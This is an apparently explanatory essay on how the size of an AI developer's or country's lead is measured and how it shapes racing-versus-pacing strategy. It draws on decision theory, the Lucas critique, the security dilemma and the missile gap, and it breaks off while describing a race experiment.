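# AI lead size as an outcome of actors' strategies rather than a fixed parameter

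## What is an AI lead, and how does its size enter strategy?

An AI lead is the distance between the most advanced developer of artificial intelligence and the next one. These developers can be companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States or Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, or countries, which in practice means the United States and China. The actor ahead is the leader and the actor behind is the follower. The frontier is the highest AI capability that any actor has reached at a given time.

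Lead size matters because many plans for handling very advanced AI take it as a starting point. A developer with a two-year lead could stop and study a worrying system for much longer than one with a two-week lead before a rival built something similar. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that each extra month of lead helps safety, because a tight race pushes both sides to drop their caution.

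A company's lead and its country's lead can be very different sizes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, beating the previous best of 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's nearest competitor is therefore another American company, five points behind, while the United States' lead is measured against the closest Chinese company. If Anthropic alone slowed down, OpenAI would probably take the lead well before any Chinese company did.

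Bauschard (2026) complained in *The Race to What?* that people who talk about leading in AI seldom say which capabilities they mean, how large the lead is or how long it will last. The complaint is fair, and the answers depend a good deal on the unit used to measure the lead.

### Months, compute and index points

AI leads are most often measured in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail closed models, which companies offer only as a service. The lag is the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a composite of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score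 93 days earlier.

The lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. Neither model changed in between, but a lag counted this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, and then it drops. Any single figure in months depends partly on when it was measured. At release, the major open-weight models on Raschka's chart were mostly between two and six months behind.

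Another way to measure a lead is to count compute, the chips and computing capacity that developers use to train, study and run AI models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an October essay for the research organisation Forethought, put the American advantage over China at about 9 to 1. Parrack argues that this margin, rather than the research lead of a few months, would let the United States slow down. Parrack put the ratio between one leading American lab and a Chinese counterpart lower, at about 3.5 to 1. Bogaart and colleagues reported Epoch's count of chip imports, in which 72% of global AI compute since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about 7 to 1. That count records where the hardware is located, so it does not credit China with any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

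The remaining unit is points on a capability scale. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or four months. Its earlier estimate was 7 points and three months. Because a point has no natural meaning, Epoch explains that 8 points is about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

Small gaps on such a scale can also be noise. Bogaart and colleagues described a new scoring method that gives the probability that one model is really better than another. It gave a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is better than Claude Fable 5.1. The probability that Astra is better than Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, was only 72%, so a company can top the table and still have a fair chance of not being ahead.

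### Why the measures disagree

An AI lead can look very different depending on whether it is measured by compute, an input to AI development, or by benchmark scores, an output. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that ten times the compute roughly corresponds to a lead of one to two years, or half to one full model generation (the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is one generation). By that estimate, a 9-to-1 compute ratio in America's favor should put China a year or more behind. But the measured lag of the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, is three or four months.

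Suppose the effective compute behind the best models (raw compute, adjusted for better methods) grows by a constant factor each year. The exchange rate above implies a factor between 3 and 10. But for a ninefold advantage to give a lead of only four months, the factor would have to be 9 × 9 × 9, or 729. Even the 3.5-to-1 ratio between single labs would need growth of about 43-fold a year. Either the followers get much more out of their chips than the exchange rate implies, or the leaders' public models do not reflect all the compute the leaders have.

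Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looked at the first possibility. Companies with perhaps a tenth of the leaders' compute had stayed roughly the same distance behind them in capability. They can copy published ideas and train on the outputs of stronger models, which is called distillation. The essay tentatively concluded that distillation makes a tenfold gap several times smaller but does not close it. It also guessed that the capability gap had held steady because the overall compute gap had not changed much, but noted that data on total compute budgets were lacking.

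Pilz, Heim and Brown's paper on compute efficiency describes how a persistent lag can arise. As chips and methods improve, reaching any given capability costs less, so more actors can afford it. The same improvements let the biggest spender reach new capabilities without spending more, so by the time followers reach a capability, the leader has already moved beyond it.

The measured lead also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. A likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. If so, the private-question figure is closer to the true lead, and the leads people usually quote are too short.

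Leads also differ from one skill to another. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, Barry scored models on cybersecurity alone and found that the top open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cyber evaluations on slightly older models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. For concerns about hacking, these estimates are more relevant than Raschka's three months for general capability, which is shorter than both.

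### The same months can mean a larger gap

A four-month lead that is small in a slow field can be enormous in a fast one, because the gap in capability is the number of months multiplied by the progress made per month.

One way to measure a model's capability is by the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. If that length doubles every D months, a leader who is L months ahead can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as the follower can. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag of open models at about 4.4 months and the doubling time for closed models at 5.5 months, which gives a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74. When the follower can manage a ten-hour task, the leader can manage one of about seventeen hours.

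The same 4.4-month lead produces a larger capability gap when the field moves faster. With a doubling time of three months, the leader's tasks are 2.8 times as long as the follower's. With a doubling time of one month, they are 21 times as long, and the follower goes from being slightly weaker to far weaker.

On an index, where progress looks more like a steady climb, the gap in points is the lead in months multiplied by the points the frontier gains each month. Epoch's 8 points over four months is 2 points a month. If the frontier rose by 6 points a month, a four-month lead would be a gap of 24 points, three times the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Bogaart and colleagues noted that scores have already been rising faster since late 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering, so a four-month lead in 2026 is a larger gap in points than it was in 2023.

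### What nobody outside can see

All these capability estimates compare public models, but companies do not release everything they build. Raschka noted that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. That September, OpenAI cancelled a release over safety concerns, which Parrack lists as a setback.

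The public lag can overstate or understate the true lag, depending on whether the follower or the leader waits longer to release its models. It equals the true lag, plus the follower's delay between building a model and releasing it, minus the leader's delay. If both wait two months, the delays cancel. If the leader waits four months and the follower one, the true lag is three months longer than the public one, so Raschka's three-month public lag would mean a true lag of six months.

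Most of the figures above are for open-weight models, which are only a stand-in for Chinese models when comparing countries. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, observed that Chinese labs seem to be moving towards keeping their best models proprietary. If so, open-weight figures would make China look further behind than it is, while hidden American models would make it look closer. Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months" and called such estimates necessarily uncertain. Outsiders cannot determine the true gap, and uncertainty about a rival's position also affects how each side behaves.

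### Strategy maps

A strategy map takes conditions such as lead size as inputs and returns a recommended strategy. Such maps usually need at least two inputs besides lead size.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Estimates run from days to decades, so a lead of a few months could be decisive in a fast takeoff but matter little in a slow one.

The offence–defence balance is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend. A leader can tolerate a follower close behind if defending is easy, but if attacking is easy, the follower can do great harm with a system some months out of date. The lead then protects people only if the leader uses it to prepare. Software security has already seen a small version of this. According to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April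 2026 than in all of 2025. The defenders had a stronger tool for roughly half a year, yet by late October, as Bogaart and colleagues described, Epoch's researchers had used the freely downloadable GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six recent Firefox versions in an offline test, for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

A map from lead size to strategy often returns a choice between two routes to safety. A pivotal act is a decisive step by one leader that removes the danger posed by everyone else's AI, for example by using its own system to prevent rivals from completing theirs. A pivotal process reaches the same end gradually, through many actors who agree on rules, inspect one another and improve their defences. A pivotal act requires a large lead, because the leader has to finish before anyone can catch up or interfere, while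 a pivotal process can work with a small lead or none.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the classic reasoning in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he defined a decisive strategic advantage as a superiority in technology and other means large enough for one actor to dominate the world completely. Whether the leading project gets one depends mainly on its distance from the next project and the duration of the takeoff. If the lead is three months and the takeoff lasts three weeks, the leader finishes more than two months before the follower begins, and has no comparable rival during that time. If the takeoff lasts ten years, both projects are in progress together for nearly all of it, and the leader may never be far enough ahead to dominate. With a takeoff of intermediate length, the outcome could go either way. Bostrom treated the gap as something that could change, and discussed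 how the spread of ideas from leader to follower would narrow it.

More recent maps of strategies are closer to policy. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends one plan for the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and compares it with four others. The plans give the lead different roles. *AI 2040* describes the recommended plan, Plan A, at length, and *What Is AI 2040?*, an explainer by the company Timewell, has short labels for the rest. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, had already sorted strategies by letter in his 2025 essay *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*.

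| Plan | What happens | What the plan needs from the lead |
|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China make a deal, and superintelligence waits until 2040 | Nothing: dozens of companies catch up to the frontier by design |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and spends its lead on safety | As long a lead as sabotage can produce |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | Whatever margin the company has when the time comes |
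| D | Companies keep racing at full speed | Nothing, since nobody spends the lead on safety |
| S | All frontier development stops indefinitely | Nothing, as long as the stop holds |

The size of the lead matters most in Plan C. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) uses that name for a broader group of plans in which there is no global pause and the race continues. The leading companies that take safety seriously stop just short of superintelligence, use their most advanced systems for safety research, and resume at the last moment before a less careful rival overtakes them. A six-month lead therefore gives them six months for this research.

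In Alexander's version, several careful companies can pause together, and their joint lead is then measured against the nearest company outside the group. If Anthropic alone were willing to pause, it would have only its lead over OpenAI. If OpenAI and Google joined, the lead would be measured against the next company behind them, so the group would gain months without any further technical progress.

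Some forecasters doubt that the leading developer will be months ahead. The AI Futures Project does not expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead, or to slow down alone if it did. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous critique, attributes to Anthropic a plan to race ahead, use its lead for safety research and then gamble on a pivotal act. It estimates that the company will have less than a month for that research. Both forecasters expect the present race to continue.

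Anthropic argues in its own paper that the United States and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, compared with several months today, if they tighten controls on chips and curb distillation. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs in question and has an interest in the answer, but its estimate, like Plan B and Alexander's joint pause, treats the size of the lead as both an input to strategy and a result of it. A leader who uses a strategy map to choose between racing and slowing down, based on its present lead, will therefore change that lead by acting on the choice.

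## What goes wrong when a lead is treated as a fixed fact?

A leader who follows a strategy map measures its lead, finds the matching column and adopts the strategy that scores best there. This works when the decision does not affect what was measured, as when someone checks the weather before deciding whether to take an umbrella. It can fail for an AI lead, because choosing to race or pace (deliberately advance AI more slowly than one could) may change the size of the lead and therefore which column applies.

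The statistician Leonard Savage set out the standard way to describe such a decision in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). Acts are the things a person can choose, states are the ways the world might be, and each act has a consequence in each state. In Savage's example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that is either good or rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. If the egg is rotten, breaking it into the bowl ruins the other five. Using the saucer protects them but leaves a saucer to wash.

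The cook's utility for a consequence is a number that measures how much the cook values it. An act's expected utility is the average of its utilities across the possible states, weighted by each state's probability. If one act has a higher utility than another in every state, it dominates the other, and its expected utility is higher whatever the probabilities are. Dominance therefore lets someone choose between acts without estimating probabilities. If racing were better whether a lead was large or small, a planner who did not know the lead's size could still be sure that racing was the better choice.

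But this shortcut uses the same probabilities for both acts. That is fine for the omelet, since the cook's choice does not affect whether the egg is rotten. It fails in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, in which a student reasons that studying for an exam is wasted effort whether they are going to pass or fail, so it is better not to study. The student has overlooked that studying raises the chance of passing.

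### Jeffrey's disarmament example

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made the same point about nuclear weapons in "Dominance, and a Fallacy", a section in the first chapter of *The Logic of Decision*. In his example, a country chooses whether to arm or disarm, and there will be either war or peace. Nuclear weapons make war worse, and they also make peace worse because of the risk of accidents. Disarming therefore seems better whatever happens.

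Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, adds illustrative numbers and assumes that the rival country will copy the choice. Arming is worth −100 in war and 0 in peace, while disarming is worth −50 in war and 50 in peace. Disarming is 50 points better in each column. But a believer in deterrence might put the chance of war at 0.1 if the country arms and 0.8 if it disarms. Then the expected utilities are:

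- Arming: 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10
- Disarming: 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 50 = −30

Arming comes out ahead even though it is worse in both columns. Dominance reasoning compares armed war with disarmed war, and armed peace with disarmed peace. For someone who thinks weapons prevent war, the comparison that matters is between armed peace (0) and disarmed war (−50).

None of this shows that deterrence works. With these utilities, arming is better only if it lowers the probability of war by more than 0.5, which is a large reduction. Jeffrey, quoted in the blog post *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011), points out that the dominance argument needs the extra premise that "the probabilities of the conditions are the same" whichever act one performs. A supporter of disarmament could defend that premise by arguing that nuclear weapons deter deliberate war but make accidental war more likely by the same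 amount. The two sides would then be arguing about what causes wars, a question they could skip when relying on the dominance argument alone.

### Racing and pacing in one table

An AI leader's choice can have the same structure. Suppose what matters is whether the lead is large or small when dangerous systems arrive. The numbers in this table are illustrative, and a higher number means a better outcome, counting both safety and competitive position.

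| | Large lead | Small lead |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 80 | 40 |
| Pace | 70 | 30 |

Racing is 10 points better in each column, so a planner who treats the lead as fixed will race.

Now suppose that racing provokes rivals and pacing calms them, so that the chance of a large lead is 0.3 after racing and 0.7 after pacing. The expected values are:

- Racing: 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40 = 52
- Pacing: 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58

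Pacing is the better strategy in that case. If the probabilities are reversed, because rivals press on regardless and a leader who slows down loses ground, racing is worth 68 and pacing 42. A planner who ignored the effect on the lead would still have correctly chosen racing, but would have thought it 10 points better than pacing instead of 26. The effect of strategy on the lead can therefore favour either racing or pacing, depending on how rivals respond.

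To find how strong the effect must be, let r be the probability of a large lead after racing and p the probability after pacing. Racing is worth 80r + 40(1 − r), or 40 + 40r. Pacing is worth 70p + 30(1 − p), or 30 + 40p. Pacing is better when 30 + 40p is greater than 40 + 40r, that is, when p − r is greater than 0.25. If pacing raised the chance of a large lead only from 0.4 to 0.6, racing would still be better, with a value of 56 against 54.

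The threshold of 0.25 is racing's advantage within a column (10 points) divided by the value of having a large lead instead of a small one (40 points). If a large lead were worth 100 points more than a small one, the threshold would be only 0.1. So the more a planner thinks lead size matters, the less safe it is to treat the lead as fixed, because a smaller effect of strategy on the lead can reverse the answer.

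A typical strategy map recommends pacing with a large lead and racing with a small one. The example fits this pattern if the value of pacing with a large lead rises from 70 to 90. A leader with a large lead today would then follow the map and pace. But suppose the lead has a 0.5 chance of still being large at the critical time if the leader paces, and a 0.9 chance if it races. Racing is then worth 76 and pacing 60. The leader would choose wrongly despite measuring its current lead correctly, because the outcome depends on the size of the lead at the critical time.

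### Columns that the choice cannot move

A company's present lead is fixed, because nothing the company decides now can change how good its rival's best model already is. A decision table can treat the present lead this way, provided its columns describe something the choice cannot affect.

Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, describes a general way to draw such columns, in which each state specifies what would result from each available act. With two acts and two possible leads, there are four states. The values come from the first table.

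| | Large either way | Large only after racing | Large only after pacing | Small either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 80 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Pace | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 |

Each column already covers how rivals would respond to either choice, so the leader's choice no longer affects which column is true. Racing no longer dominates, because it loses by 40 to 70 if the lead would be large only after pacing. Treating the lead as fixed deletes the two middle columns. Schipper warns against this kind of shortcut because an analyst who leaves out states has assumed, without evidence, that they do not matter.

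Let b be the probability that the lead would be large only after racing, and c the probability that it would be large only after pacing. Racing is better by 10 − 40(c − b) points on average, so pacing is better when c − b is greater than 0.25, the same threshold as before.

The formula also partly justifies ignoring the effect. Planners who have no idea whether racing or pacing is better for the lead might set b equal to c, and racing is then still 10 points better on average. But if b and c are both 0.3, there is a 30% chance that pacing is the better choice by 30 points. Knowing the true column in advance would therefore be worth 9 points on average, almost as much as racing's average advantage.

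The rows can also be made more realistic by including whole plans, such as "race until the lead reaches six months, then pause", because Savage regarded the choice of a plan as a single decision. At the extreme, this would mean planning for every contingency in life, which Savage called "utterly ridiculous" and thought impossible even for a picnic. People have to simplify, and Savage could offer no precise rule for choosing simplifications. Treating the lead as fixed is one such simplification, and in this example it is harmless if the choice of strategy shifts the chance of a large lead by much less than 0.25.

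### Causes and signs

Philosophers disagree about what it means for a state to depend on an act. In evidential decision theory, which Jeffrey developed, the decision-maker uses the probability of each state given that they perform the act. In causal decision theory, they consider only what the act would bring about.

Evidential and causal decision theory lead to different recommendations when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, discusses tobacco companies' old claim that a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer. If this were true, giving up smoking would be good news about one's genes but would not prevent cancer. An evidential decision theorist would apparently have to recommend giving up anyway, while a causal decision theorist would see no reason to. In *Decision*, Jeffrey later questioned whether such cases are real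 decisions at all, since a smoker whose genes had settled the matter would only be discovering the choice.

The dispute makes no difference to the racing example, because the lead depends causally on the actors' choices. Training runs produce better models, publications give followers something to copy, and a rival who sees the leader speed up can decide to spend more. Theorists on both sides would use the probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 and get 52 and 58. Skyrms (1990) points out in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that Savage's theory also gives the right answer when the acts have no causal influence on the states. The four-column table meets that condition.

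However, the probabilities must describe what racing or pacing would cause, and historical data may not show that. Leaders may race because a rival is close behind, so racing and small leads would go together in the record even if racing had no effect on the lead. A planner who took 0.3 and 0.7 from that record would be mistaking correlation for causation. Causal and evidential decision theorists could also disagree if two rivals thought very much alike. The leader's restraint would then be evidence that the follower was showing restraint too, even if neither could observe the other. Only the evidential theorists would count that in favour of pacing.

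### The Lucas critique

Economists faced a similar problem in the 1970s. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that models fitted to past data could not predict the effects of a new policy, even if they forecast well in the short term. The equations in these models describe how people behave. People choose their behaviour partly in response to the policies they expect, so a new policy changes the equations.

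One of Lucas's examples is the Phillips curve, a relation between inflation and unemployment. Models that included it implied that a government could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting higher inflation. In Lucas's account, producers see the price of their own goods rise and cannot tell how much of the increase is general inflation. They mistake some of it for stronger demand for their goods, and produce more. In simplified form, with k as a positive constant:

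output = normal output + k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose producers expect 2% inflation. In years when inflation happens to be 4%, output is above normal, and an economist sees a stable trade-off in the data. But if the government aims for 4% every year, producers come to expect 4%. The gap between actual and expected inflation falls to zero, and output returns to normal while inflation stays high.

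The measured lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones could mislead in the same way. Epoch AI estimates this lag at four months, but its data come almost entirely from a period when the leading companies were racing. During a pause, followers might slow down because they had fewer new models to learn from, or speed up because they saw a chance to take the lead. The historical lag doesn't show which would happen, so a leader that paused for three months couldn't assume it would still be a month ahead.

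Expectations can make a large difference to how actors respond to a policy. Lucas looked at a tax credit for business investment, which earlier researchers had analysed as if firms expected it to be permanent. Firms that expect a credit to end soon have a reason to invest while it lasts. For a credit that is absent for five years on average and then present for one, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large as the earlier method implied. Similarly, rivals might respond quite differently to a single unexpected pause than to a published rule that the leader will pause whenever its lead exceeds four months, because they could prepare for the rule.

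Even if rivals adapt slowly, a planner can't assume that old patterns will hold for long enough. In economics, Lucas considered the argument that people adapt slowly and rejected it as a defence. Some responses are immediate, such as the change in spending when a government announces a temporary tax. Slow responses still matter if they arrive before the plan ends. A follower's decision to build more data centres may barely improve its models for a year, so it would hardly affect a six-week pause, but it could ruin a strategy meant to last until superintelligence arrives.

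The critique has limits. Lucas thought that economists' short-term forecasts were good and likely to improve, and measurements of AI leads can likewise help predict what will happen if everyone carries on as before. The critique also doesn't establish how much people will change their behaviour in response to a new policy. Keynesian economists questioned whether such changes could explain why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s. The effect of strategy on an AI lead could also be small, and we can only find out from evidence about how rivals behave.

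### Three versions of the claim

People who say that an AI lead is not fixed may mean only that it changes over time, as Raschka's measured lag does from day to day. But a lead could change without anyone's strategy changing it. Lucas discussed forecasting methods in which the numbers in a model drift at random, each new value being the old one plus a random step. He thought that some of the drift in economic models was random, for example because of new technology, but that some was a systematic response to policy. If AI leads only drifted at random, planners could keep using strategy maps and simply measure the lead more often.

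A stronger claim is that the leader's own choice changes the lead. If this is true, dominance reasoning is no longer safe, and the examples in the tables require no stronger claim. A graph of past leads cannot establish it, however steep the line, because it doesn't show what the lead would have been under a different strategy. The size of the effect also matters. In the first table, an effect of 0.05 on the chance of a large lead would be too small to change the decision.

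The strongest claim is that the lead has no value apart from the choices of all sides. As a claim about the present, this is false. The models already exist, and their relative quality is a fact even when outsiders measure it badly. Economists would call the lead a state variable: it has a definite value now, and the actors' choices move it over time. (This is a different use of "state" from Savage's.)

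The claim that a lead has no fixed size is much more plausible when it is about the future. How far ahead the United States will be in 2028 may depend on whether both countries race, only the United States slows down, or both do. Even then, each side's existing chips and expertise limit the range of possible leads. If the leader could predict exactly how the follower would respond to each of its strategies, it could assign one future lead to each strategy and choose as before. That becomes harder when each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, which is a problem that game theory studies.

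## Do rivals speed up when the leader races, and slow down when it slows?

Pacing beat racing in the first decision table because rivals were assumed to speed up when the leader races and slow down when it paces. How real rivals behave can be described simply with a response ratio, k, the extra progress the follower makes for each unit of extra progress the leader makes.

Suppose the leader is 8 points ahead on Epoch's index and both sides gain 2 points a month, so the lead is four months. The leader then speeds up to 3 points a month for a year, which gives it 12 extra points. If the follower doesn't react (k = 0), the gap grows to 20 points. If the follower matches the whole increase (k = 1), the gap is still 8 points, but at 3 points a month that is a lead of less than three months. The gap in points shrinks only if the follower speeds up by more than the leader does (k > 1). If it speeds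 up by 1.5 times as much (k = 1.5), the gap falls to 2 points.

A rival that speeds up in response therefore doesn't always cancel what the leader gains by racing, but both sides do reach dangerous systems sooner. The same ratio applies when the leader slows down. A leader that drops from 2 points a month to 1 for six months loses 6 points of its 8-point lead if the follower keeps its pace, and none if the follower slows by the same amount.

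### Why racing might provoke a rival

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz described the "security dilemma". A state that arms for its own safety makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too, and the first state may end up no safer than before. This can happen even if no state has aggressive aims. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when other states can't tell whether a state is preparing to attack or to defend itself.

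AI does badly on the second count, because a model that finds software flaws helps both people who want to fix them and people who want to exploit them. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who said, in response to Mythos Preview, the model that helped repair Firefox, that China was "still sharpening" its swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun.

Fear of losing is stronger if the loser can never recover. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted China's access to chips and expertise partly because of a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) would dominate irreversibly. A Chinese official who believed the same would have the same reason to hurry.

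Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. A government would race because it expected superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage. If rival governments are rational and expect this too, they will see the leader's project as a threat to their survival and may attack it before it is finished. Each side will also be tempted to skimp on safety, so the winner may build a system it cannot control. A government that won and kept control would hold enough power to endanger democracy at home.

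Some researchers conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it fears the other won't. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing even if the other holds back. If they are right, the follower loses its reason to race once it can verify that the leader is holding back. But this is true only if both governments believe that winning a race would probably go badly. A government that expects to win safely, or that doubts superintelligence is near, has no such reason to hold back.

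A rival that fears falling behind speeds up only if someone funds the effort. In the space race, the Soviet leadership did not commit to landing a person on the Moon until August 1964, three years after President Kennedy announced the American goal. Companies can react much faster. In December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's management declared a "code red", as *The New York Times* reported, and by April 2023 Google had merged its two main AI labs. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, but he concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

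### Threatened sabotage

Rivals can also shorten a lead by holding the leader back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) describes a standoff, called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could start with spying, move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and as a last resort attack power plants or data centres. They would have a motive whether they expected the leader to succeed or to lose control of its system, since either could be disastrous for them.

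Under such a threat, a larger lead can be more dangerous for the leader. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine. The report warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became durable. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window".

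For sabotage to work, though, a rival needs to know how close the project is, and outsiders have trouble measuring even public leads to within a month or two. The rival also needs to hit something the leader can't quickly replace, and a model's weights can survive in a backup after an attack on a data centre. A threat the leader doesn't believe gives it no reason to slow down. If the leader half believes the threat, it may speed up and hide its project better.

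### Race rhetoric

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race carries dangers separate from those of an actual race or of somebody winning it. People who believe they are in a race may cut corners on safety and stop talking to the other side, even if the other side isn't racing.

By 2025, American companies and officials were citing a Chinese drive for superintelligence as a reason to avoid regulation. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found the evidence for such a drive weak and warned that Beijing might take American talk of dominance seriously and start the race that Americans accused it of running. This is an example of reflexivity, in which acting on a description of a situation changes the situation.

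Rhetoric can also spoil an offer to slow down. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for slower AI development, but he also warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and asked for continued limits on chip sales. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, reported that a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". A reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), argued that nobody should expect China to negotiate after such descriptions. It mentioned a study in which negative portrayals of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating against common threats, but acknowledged that the study was about the public, not leaders. Beijing might have given much the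 same answer to a politer essay, since it has its own reasons to oppose anything that preserves an American lead.

### Rivals that cannot go faster, or give up

A leader that races can't speed up a follower that is already going as fast as it can. Anthropic says that Chinese labs have excellent researchers and strong state support, but too little compute to keep up. It adds that executives at top Chinese labs name scarce compute as a chief constraint, and that Beijing began its largest chip programmes years before the United States restricted chip sales. If this is right, k is close to zero for now, and American companies can race without making Chinese ones any faster.

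A follower already moving as fast as its compute allows has no reason to slow down when the leader does. The shortage of compute that makes racing look safe, because the follower can't speed up in response, also means the leader loses ground for as long as it holds back. Spending on chip factories and power stations can raise the follower's limit, but it may do nothing for a year and a great deal in five, so the follower's response could be near zero in a short race and large in a long one.

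A follower can also give up, as it does in some formal models of races. The Soviet Moon programme came close to doing so because of the American lead. Its N1 rocket failed on all four launches between 1969 and 1972, and after the American landings, coming second offered little prestige. Moscow halted the programme in 1974 and concentrated on space stations. The American effort had drawn the Soviets into the race, but its success later helped push them out. AI followers have less reason to quit, because a model some months behind the frontier still earns money and has military uses.

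### The missile gap

Actors respond to the lead they believe exists, which can differ greatly from the real one. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, using a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. American intelligence soon projected that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles by about 1962. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election, although the United States was ahead. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed the launch sites, the estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25, and the usual count today is four.

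The mistaken belief that the Soviets led in missiles helped cause an American build-up. Kennedy accelerated the Polaris submarine and Minuteman missile programmes in 1961, and the United States eventually had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He blamed an "action-reaction phenomenon". The Soviets did react, putting missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to offset American superiority, and by about 1970 they had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

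Fear of a missile gap was not the only reason for the American buildup. McNamara had told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, and Kennedy still asked for more missiles the following month. The air force, its suppliers and their supporters in Congress wanted them. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter pointed out in 1974 that later American forecasts of the Soviet arsenal had been too low, and that American spending on strategic weapons had fallen while that arsenal grew. Another defence secretary, Harold Brown, said of the Soviets in 1979, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

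The safest lesson is that a leader that can't see its rival's work may race even when the rival isn't racing. AI companies could make the same mistake because they can test one another's released models but not their unreleased ones.

### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment on how individuals respond to a rival in a race. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished, and the rest failed comprehension tests, timed out or dropped out. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Their average age was 28.5, and 44% were South African.

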